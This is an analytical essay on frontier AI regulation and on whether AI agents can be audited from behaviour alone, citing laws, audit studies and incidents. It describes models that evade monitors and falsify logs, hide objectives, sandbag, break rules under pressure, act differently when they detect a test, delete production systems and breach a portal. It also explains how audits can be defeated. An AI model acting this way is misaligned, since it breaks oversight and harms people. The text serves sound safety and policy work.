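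The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the emergency power would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on those grounds. The provision does not specify what evidence about the model should lead to an order.

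### When a model deceives its own developer

All three American texts require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The FRONTIER Act defines them more broadly than the state laws do.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the weights | Always an incident | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury |
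| A catastrophic risk causes harm | An incident | An incident |
| Loss of control of the model | Always an incident | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | An incident under certain conditions | An incident under the same conditions |

The deception clause concerns what a model tends to do, and it can apply before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer uses its newest model to run experiments on the company's own computers, where a monitor blocks connections to the outside internet. During ordinary work, the model finds a way past the monitor and alters a log to make the connection look routine. The model has deceived the developer and defeated its monitoring.

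The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The first condition is sensible, because developers deliberately try to provoke models into deceiving them, and a duty to report every resulting deception as an incident would punish the companies that test most. But a laboratory test may give the earliest warning of a dangerous tendency, and under this condition the government would learn of it only if it appeared in a risk assessment.

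The second condition leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. A model that altered the log might also hide much worse behaviour, or it might have been making a clumsy attempt to finish a task. If the developer decided that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, it would have nothing to report under this clause.

The clause also covers only deception of the developer. If the hiring agent falsely told a recruiter that it had checked an applicant's right to work, the deception would matter a great deal to the employer but would not be a critical safety incident. The clause does not require anyone to examine the model's activations for signs of deception. A false log entry is enough evidence, and a developer that never looked for one might never have anything to report.

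The FRONTIER Act's broader coverage of lost control could matter more in practice. When sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said that a leading AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. California's loss-of-control clause would not apply if nobody was injured. The same event might well be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill does not define loss of control.

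The laws also set different reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three require disclosure within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the content of those frameworks has legal consequences. The three leading American developers have taken different approaches to alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

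The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its main safeguards to capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It treats deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research subjects, without the same formal thresholds. For a capable model that might be misaligned, the framework suggests several arguments the company could make, such as that the model reliably follows instructions or that monitoring is good enough to catch it when it doesn't.

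Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, concentrates on whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control. Its first safeguard is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Monitoring is practical while models need to write out difficult plans, but the written reasoning may not show everything that determines an answer. Google DeepMind treats the next safeguard as a research problem.

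The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an affirmative case once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In it, Anthropic would have to identify the risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic still relies heavily on behavioural tests.

Anthropic has also used interpretability before a release. In September 2025 its researchers identified activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, suppressed it, and checked whether the model behaved worse. This addresses a weakness in all three companies' behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. However, none of the three 2025 frameworks required a particular finding about a model's activations before release.

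Companies can also revise these documents. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not stop the developer from lowering its standards. The text by Samwald and colleagues is stricter because it requires a signatory's framework to stay at least state of the art.

### How a failed test could stop a release

Suppose a developer finds, a few weeks before a planned release, that its new model deceives people more often than the last one and has trouble staying within authorised tasks. The company decides the model falls short of its standards and shelves it.

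An employer would fear that an agent with access to its applicant database might not stay within its authorised tasks. If the developer decided that a model with this problem was unfit, that one decision would keep the problem out of every product that might have used the model, including those of vendors who would never have tested for it. The developer could make that decision from tests of behaviour alone, without finding the cause of the deception in the weights.

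But each developer would set its own standard. SB 53 could hold a developer to its standard if it appeared in the published framework, but would not require a rival to adopt one. The EU Code comes closer to requiring one, because signatories must test for propensities and justify the risk that remains, but a rival with the same test results might argue that its monitoring made the risk acceptable. The tests would also catch only faults that appeared during testing, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass.

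### How deep each provision goes

The provisions differ in how much they require anyone to learn about, or change in, the model itself.

| Provision | Where it appears | Depth of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Documentation |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | EU Code | Documentation, including samples of behaviour |
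| Report deception that subverts the developer's controls | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Documentation of observed behaviour |
| Assess whether a model has catastrophic capabilities | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Behavioural testing, by methods the developer mostly chooses |
| Test capabilities and propensities with realistic tools | EU Code | Behavioural testing |
| Undergo independent audits and verification | FRONTIER Act | Mostly documentation; inspection of internals if the work reasonably requires it |
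| Give evaluators access to activations and gradients | EU Code | Inspection of internals, where appropriate |
| Check training data for tampering | EU Code | Inspection of internals |
| Secure the weights | EU Code; the American texts require a description of the developer's practices | A requirement on access to the internals, but not on their content |
| Filter training data or fine-tune the model | EU Code | A change to the internals, offered only as an example |
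| Release a model only if its risk is acceptable | EU Code | A requirement on the result, which the developer may meet without changing the internals |

The EU Code is the only one of the four that expressly calls for inspection of the internals. Its firmest such provision is the check on training data, but a developer may substitute another measure that protects against sabotage. Access to activations depends on what is appropriate for the evaluation. A developer could argue that behavioural tests are enough for a given risk, and today that would often be reasonable.

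None of the four requires particular weights or activations. The Code's security rules come closest to a binding requirement on the internals, but they restrict who can access the weights rather than what the weights do. A rule such as "the model must contain no mechanism for deception" would be very hard to enforce, because researchers cannot yet reliably recognise every such mechanism. It might also encourage developers to train away the signs inspectors look for while the deception continues in another form.

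The Code may still become more demanding without any amendment, because it repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond existing best practice. If examining activations became the best way to detect deception, a signatory would find it much harder to rely on behaviour alone. SB 53's requirements would change more slowly, since the developers it covers need only describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

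### Developers below the thresholds

Rules for the most capable models leave out most of the companies that make models, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act regard as an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin argues that the act covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and lets smaller ones spend their time on technology instead of paperwork. Focusing on the most advanced models also makes sense for safety, because new and dangerous abilities usually appear in them first, so testing them gives everyone else some warning.

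The warning lasts only a limited time, because what only the largest companies can build this year may be cheap to build in a few years. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of that danger. A large company's model falls outside the American rules if training took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, however capable the model is. Better training methods will make capable models below the threshold more common. The FRONTIER Act requires its new official to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold, but the official can only raise it. If a better method let companies build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The AI Act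 is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below that level on other grounds, including their autonomy.

Financial thresholds create different gaps. The FRONTIER Act's "large" category requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would include a company that spent heavily but earned far less than California's threshold of $500 million a year. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework and audit duties. If it had trained a frontier model, it would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it released the model.

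A company can also create risk by modifying someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a small firm that downloaded a frontier model and used a little compute to train away its refusals would probably not qualify. The EU Code addresses this indirectly by requiring the original developer's safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A company that publishes its model's weights should therefore assume that someone will try to remove the refusals, and ask whether the model would still be safe enough without them.

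### Harm that comes from the configuration

The other main objection is that a safe model can become part of a harmful agent. For example, a vendor's prompt might tell a fair hiring model to value "uninterrupted experience". Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, and retraining it might not be the right remedy.

The American texts exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model did not materially contribute to it. Every agent combines a model with other software, so developers might often invoke this exclusion. That argument should rarely succeed when an agent carries out a cyberattack, because the model would usually supply the plan and much of the code. It would be more persuasive if a model correctly read a chemical plant's temperature and faulty control software then opened the wrong valve.

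The EU Code accounts for configuration without regulating vendors. It applies to models, not AI systems, but says developers should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software others may build the model into. Tests therefore have to use realistic tools. The developer must also update its Model Report if new tools or uses materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A developer that sells its own agents must monitor the model inside them too.

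The FRONTIER Act treats a new feature as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that gave its chat model control of a user's computer might have to publish a new report even though the weights were the same. But the duty falls on the developer, so a vendor that added the same ability to its own product would not trigger it.

These provisions work best for configurations that many vendors share, such as access to a web browser or a terminal, and poorly for those specific to one deployment, such as an employer's job criteria or the notes an agent has built up over six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI, which suggests that its sponsors do not expect developers to anticipate every use. A developer cannot test a prompt before it is written, so the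 vendor that puts "uninterrupted experience" in a prompt has to check how the phrase affects people with career gaps.

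## Whether an agent can be judged by its behaviour alone

The hiring vendor can test its prompt without access to the model's weights by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and comparing the scores. If 300 randomly chosen pairs all receive matching scores, the vendor can use Zhou's formula for replays, with the same 5% threshold, to rule out a fault that affects more than about 1% of applications.

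The formula assumes that the test applications resemble the ones the agent will meet in use, and that the model treats both the same way. Disagreements about behavioural evidence mostly concern this assumption. Some people think tests and logs are enough to judge an agent that operates within firm limits, because testing finds the common faults, the limits contain the rare ones, and the logs reveal the rest. Others think judging an agent also requires examining its internals, because two models can behave alike in tests but differently in use.

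Two models can differ in ways that a given set of tests misses. This is a reason to inspect the internals only if an inspection would find the difference, and a reason to distrust limits and logs only if they would fail to catch it before it did serious harm.

### Searching for planted faults

To study the value of inspection, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether people can find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its own scoring and to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. Access seems to have mattered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only prompt the model did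 not.

This favours deeper access, but the evidence comes from one model and four teams. A team that has both the weights and the training data may also learn more from reading the data than from interpreting the weights.

Human teams can search a model for a hidden behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which could start afresh each time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It searched each model 16 times with each tool and ended every search with ten guesses.

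| What the investigator could use | Searches that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from inputs and outputs alone. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but did slightly worse than chat on the models with the most effective training against confessing. The honesty tool did badly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

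Finding evidence was often easier than working out what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, pointed to competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Someone examining the hiring model could have the same difficulty, because a feature labelled "employment history" would be unsurprising and the examiner would still have to suspect career gaps in particular.

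Bias experiments give similarly mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes 163 clinical models that researchers audited for planted biases in medical reasoning. All three methods that used the models' internals helped the auditing agent find racial bias, but for age bias, a method that steers the model's activations lowered the recovery score by 0.21. A developer that validated its tools on one kind of bias could therefore be badly wrong about another.

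*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. One team prepared five models, some of them built to underperform in tests, and tried to mislead a second team that had to identify which ones. After 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. After another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

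Classifiers that looked for signs of deception in the activations were more informative than the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms, and the searchers could not tell which readings to trust. Additional training worked better, restoring the full performance of every underperforming model. However, it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding something. Taylor and colleagues studied only a few models with a single team of searchers, so they offer no statistical guarantees.

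All these faults were deliberate, and most came from a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make them easier to find than a fault that arises from many parts of ordinary training, as a prejudice against career gaps probably would.

### Rules under pressure

Tests can miss something important even when an agent has no hidden objective. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* gave twelve models an openly stated rule and varied the circumstances. Each model played a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat and had to recommend one of five suppliers. Its prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week.

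The table gives the share of recommendations that complied, for four of the models.

| Model | Rule stated as a requirement | Requirement, plus a small and unlikely fine | Rule stated as a fact | Fact, plus the small fine and an urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 0% |

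Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but some differences are large. Mentioning a small fine made Gemini much less likely to comply, apparently because the fine cost less than a certified supplier. A larger fine that was likely to be imposed brought its compliance back to 100%. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. Before any pressure from managers or staff, the models' average compliance across all combinations of wording and fines ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would do well.

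Urgency was the only pressure under which every model failed. With no further instruction, all twelve fell to 9% or below in the condition shown in the last column. When the models were also told to obey the law regardless of what users asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100%.

The study is good evidence for behavioural testing, since it found all of this without examining any model's internals. It also shows how much the results depend on the choice of tests. A company that tried only the plainest wording would have seen perfect or nearly perfect compliance from eleven of the twelve models, and might have discovered the effect of deadlines only once the agent was in use. Software that rejected uncertified suppliers would have enforced the rule however the model reacted to a deadline.

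Someone reading the logs would have noticed most of the violations. In 96% of 6,743 cases, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. In the other 4%, it gave only reasons such as price or delivery time. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest rates of these silent violations, so a company that chose a model for its compliance record might get one whose rare failures were harder to spot.

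Some researchers would rather improve how an agent reasons about rules than rely on software to stop it. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) compare such an agent to an employee who understands a policy and follows it without supervision. Before each important action, their agent reviews the relevant rules, explains whether the action is allowed, and proceeds, changes its plan or asks a person. They tested it on a supermarket supply chain, using four scenarios with ten differently worded requests each. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the review added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

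Bandara and colleagues conclude that this works better than enforcing rules from outside, but their experiment had no externally enforced version to compare it with. One of the two errors counts against their conclusion, because a line of code comparing two numbers would have prevented it. An agent had to decide whether it could place a $45,000 order when the rules required human approval above $10,000. In one run out of ten, it found the right rules and recognised the conflict but still reached the wrong decision.

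Reasoning about rules may still work better in situations that the rule writers did not foresee. In the paper's example, an agent refused to contact an unverified supplier, but a rule already limited contact to verified suppliers, so the example is little evidence about unforeseen cases. A fair comparison would test an agent with reasoning alone, one with software checks alone and one with both on the same requests, including some that no rule covers. Bandara and colleagues recommend a fixed software check as a backup wherever compliance has to be certain.

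### Models that suspect a test

A tester who knows that a deadline may change an agent's behaviour can add one to the test, but it is much harder to stop the agent from recognising that it is being tested.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own measure is narrower. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it chose to do. On this measure, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for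 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A model that suspects it is being evaluated may not say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. Anyone relying on what the model wrote would have missed most of its awareness. Here a model's internals provide information that its behaviour does not, and developers can already use it.

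Employers need to know whether the suspicion changes how the agent acts. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but says little about whether or how it affects behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. In a task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt describing the task as part of a test of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

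The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it agrees with earlier work. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that removing a model's awareness of being in a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. A model that recognises a test will therefore tend to look safer than it is. Apollo Research expects test awareness to become harder to detect, since more capable models should also be better at hiding it.

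The hiring vendor's 300 pairs may have this problem. Real candidates don't arrive in near-identical pairs, so a model that saw both halves could easily detect a fairness test. The vendor could reduce the risk by submitting the two versions of each application weeks apart, under different names and mixed in with real applications. It could also analyse real applicants' scores, which test awareness can't distort unless the model misclassifies real applications as part of a test.

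Watching the agent in use can also provide behavioural evidence, but this is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

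### What would have prevented three incidents

Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Blocking its account from deleting production systems, or requiring an engineer's approval, would have stopped it whatever its reason for trying. Records could only have helped engineers find out what had happened and rebuild. Knowing more about the model might have warned Amazon to restrict Kiro, but the restriction would still have been needed to prevent the deletion, and an agent that can delete a live system should arguably be restricted anyway.

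The second case shows who can apply a limit. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. OpenAI could have limited the systems its agent could reach, and a stronger barrier on the portal might also have kept it out. The portal's operator had no opportunity to examine the model, because it was not dealing with OpenAI as a customer. Records were useful to the Australian authorities only once somebody shared them, three months later. Better knowledge of the model could have helped OpenAI before the breach if it had revealed a tendency to go beyond authorised systems and the company had then tightened the agent's limits.

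Knowledge of the model matters more in an incident at AISI itself. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

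A model that believes it is being tested can therefore cause harm outside the test if it mistakes real people for part of it. The investigation also shows why interviews with a model can be unreliable. Anyone who only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was harmful would have been reassured, even though its actions gave reason for concern. Cutting the test environment off from real people would have prevented the harm, even if nobody had known any of this. But other testers can learn that they need this barrier from the investigators' findings, which came from the model's actions and written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

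Limits do well in all three cases, but the comparison favours them because people notice and report outages and breaches. An agent that used its ordinary permissions to mark down thousands of applicants might never cause an incident.

### What an examiner can establish from the internals

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, the study of its internal workings. Alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and different aims can lead to the same good behaviour. They also doubt that anyone can find every hidden trigger by sending a model prompts, or rule out deceptive abilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

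Behaviour alone may be insufficient for that reason, but it doesn't follow that current tools can supply what is missing. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single next word, whereas an agent may work through hundreds of steps. They also note that many papers don't compare their methods properly with simpler ones. When researchers did compare ways of steering a model's behaviour, ordinary prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods. Most interpretability methods also require access to the model's weights.

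Interpretability is better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Suppose a researcher finds activity in the hiring model that appears whenever a CV contains a gap. When she suppresses it, applicants with gaps score higher and other applicants' scores don't change. This would be good evidence that she had found a cause of the bias, at least for the kinds of CV she tried. It would also suggest a repair and further tests.

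Even then, the finding may hold only for particular questions and prompts. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) replaced activations in a small model to locate the computation behind its answers to two kinds of question about policy texts. For questions about whether something was obligatory, the experiment located a signal in two layers, just before the model answered. The location changed when Yoo reordered the possible answers, and the signal disappeared under a different style of prompt. For questions about who held authority, the main experiment located no signal.

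Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. The tool may not detect that kind of mechanism, the examiner may have looked for the wrong thing, or the model may produce the behaviour in several ways. To prove that a mechanism is absent, an examiner would need either a nearly complete account of how the model works, which nobody has for a large language model, or a reliable estimate of how often the search misses a mechanism that is present.

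The results from Sheshadri and colleagues give a rough idea of what a clean search is worth. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

In the group of models that were hardest to investigate, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a search that found no fault would reduce the suspicion only to about 8%. That might be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but it would be poor reassurance about a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Repeating the search would help less than the formula suggests, because a method that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

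### What a law could reasonably require

A legal duty to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would therefore require proof that developers cannot yet provide. A regulator could refuse every model, or it could accept a scan that finds no such mechanism as proof. The second seems more likely once companies have products to sell, and the regulator would then be certifying models without enough evidence.

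Evidence from a model's internals can also make a weak audit look thorough. Yoo asked a language model to write 600 audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, giving it different kinds of evidence. In one condition, the model received information about another model's activations that came from the wrong passage. It cited this information almost as often as it cited the right information, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

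A small model wrote these policy summaries, and they were not expert safety audits, but the method would be useful to a regulator. An auditor could occasionally receive internal evidence from the wrong model without being told. If the auditor's conclusions stayed the same, the internal evidence probably contributed little to them. Yoo's reports were most useful when they combined the passage's text with internal evidence, which suggests using activations to support other findings rather than replace them.

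A more realistic law would require developers to disclose how they searched for faults, how often the same methods find planted faults in comparable models, and how often they raise false alarms. It could also require them to measure how a model's behaviour changes when they suppress its awareness of being tested, which would answer cheema's complaint. An authority could then set the agent's limits according to how much uncertainty remains. For example, the hiring agent might have to send a random sample of its rankings to a recruiter for blind rescoring, because nobody could show that its model was free of bias. Nobody would have to certify that a model had no faults, and the requirements could become stricter as methods improved.

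### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of the studies so far compares the two positions directly. The planted-fault exercises measure whether people can find a fault, but not how much harm it would do within well-designed limits. The compliance study measures behaviour, but nobody inspected the models to see whether their internals would have predicted the failures.

A decisive experiment would use pairs of models that behave alike on a large set of tests, but where one model in each pair behaves worse in realistic use. It would also include pairs with no such difference, to measure how often teams report differences that do not exist. Independent teams would receive randomly assigned models and equal time and money. Some would see only behaviour and logs, while others would also get the weights and activations. A separate group would get the training data, so that the benefit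 of reading it could be distinguished from the benefit of interpretability.

The organisers would then run every model as an agent in a simulated company for several months, with strict permissions, approval steps and monitoring, and add up the harm. If the teams without access to the models' internals found as many faults as the teams with it, or if those controls contained nearly all the harm from the faults they missed, there would be little reason to require inspection of internals for agents of that kind. If the teams with access found many more faults, and the missed ones did serious damage within the agents' ordinary permissions, behavioural evidence would have proved inadequate even when judged only by the harm the agents did.

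The experiment would have to be large. Fifty faulty models for each kind of access would barely be enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one, and AISI's contest used ten models in total, including the practice round. The experiment would also need some faults that nobody planted, since regulators most need to find those. Developers could help by lending the teams old versions of models in which the developers later discovered a real problem.

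## Who may inspect an agent's internals

Most inspections of real models, like experiments on borrowed ones, depend on developers being willing to give access. Suppose a regulator suspects that the hiring agent marks down applicants for career gaps and wants to know whether the model is the cause. Nobody in the agent's supply chain can see everything the regulator would need.

### What each party can see

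| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | How it could see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its job criteria, the scores and any logs the vendor shares | The vendor's prompt; anything inside the model | A better contract with the vendor |
| Software vendor | The prompt, tools, memory and logs | The weights, activations and training data | A contract with the developer, or a model with published weights |
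| Model developer | The weights, the training data, and the activations when it runs the model | How the vendor and employer use the scores; prompts it has agreed not to read | The vendor's cooperation |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its client agrees to show | Everything else in the supply chain | A legal right of access |
| Regulator | The agent's behaviour, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Anything beyond its legal powers | New powers, or help from another authority |

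Sources differ on how much access regulators have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists regulators as typically having grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat an outside regulator as a black-box investigator until the developer cooperates. Both can be right, because a regulator with strong formal powers may still start an inquiry with access only to the product.

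Some evidence also disappears before anyone asks for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that companies rarely save activations or the full text that a model read before answering. To examine how the model ranked a candidate in January, the developer would have to run the same version of the model again on the same text. The developer might need the vendor to supply that text, and might have replaced the model since. Inspecting a single past decision can therefore require two companies to cooperate, even though only one has the weights.

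### A duty without access

If a law required employers to examine the internals of any model that ranks job applicants, an employer would ask its vendor, and the vendor would ask the developer. The developer would reply with a letter stating that it had examined its model and found no unlawful bias. The employer would file the letter, having complied with the law without learning anything, and the developer would have chosen what to look for.

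Some employers might instead switch to a model with published weights, which would give them white-box access. But few employers have staff who can interpret activations, and the new model might be worse at reading CVs.

A duty to examine an agent's internals has to fall on someone who can already reach them, or come with a right of access and enough time and expertise to use it. Otherwise, whoever holds the duty can only collect assurances about the internals.

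### Why outside testing may not be enough

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They argue that an auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. This makes the search for failures much more efficient than it is for an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs, and who has to guess which inputs might cause one.

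Black-box access also makes it hard to study a system's parts separately. If the hiring vendor added a filter that raised the scores of people with career gaps, an outside tester might conclude that the model was fair. The bias would return if the vendor removed the filter or another company used the same model without it. An auditor with the weights could test the model without the filter, and could also train it a little further to see whether earlier training had removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

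Casper and colleagues want auditors to have documents, data and internal test results as well, to help them decide where to look. The researchers accept that wider access can lead to leaks of secrets, and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

Their basic argument is hard to dispute, since a white-box auditor can run every black-box test and more. But it doesn't show how much the extra tests find. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tools for finding planted faults used only inputs and outputs. Their conclusion also depends heavily on what "rigorous" means, because an audit can be good enough for one purpose and much too shallow for another.

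### Measuring what access adds

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which appeared in November 2026, replaces the general argument with measurements. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit, and then varied three resources:

- **access**, starting with the model's answer and adding its raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output;
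- **data**, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make;
- **compute**, meaning the size of the probe.

They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve shows that more data achieves the same result as deeper access, an auditor could accept either.

| Audit task | Models | What deeper access added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Very little: error fell by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 from more queries when the probe was large enough |
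| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | A lot: detection was no better than chance with predictions alone, and improved by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | An average of 0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less from each further layer |

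For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response higher for dishonesty than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The first task resembles the career-gap problem. It measures

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for application $x$, and $a$ records which group the applicant belongs to. If the agent shortlisted 50% of applicants without a career gap and 42% of those with one, $\Delta$ would be 0.08. With 50 applications in each group, an estimate of that difference would typically be off by about 0.10, so the auditor could easily miss it. With 5,000 in each group, the typical error would be about 0.01. Access to the weights would not solve the problem of having too few applications.

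The second task shows how a company could defeat such an audit. When an auditor submits an application with a career gap, the company could return the model's answer to a more convenient application. The probe could not detect this from predictions alone, however many queries it made. A developer would find it harder to fake several layers of activations consistently.

Lie detection falls between the two. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. A developer that refused to reveal any activations could therefore make up much, but not all, of the loss by supplying more transcripts.

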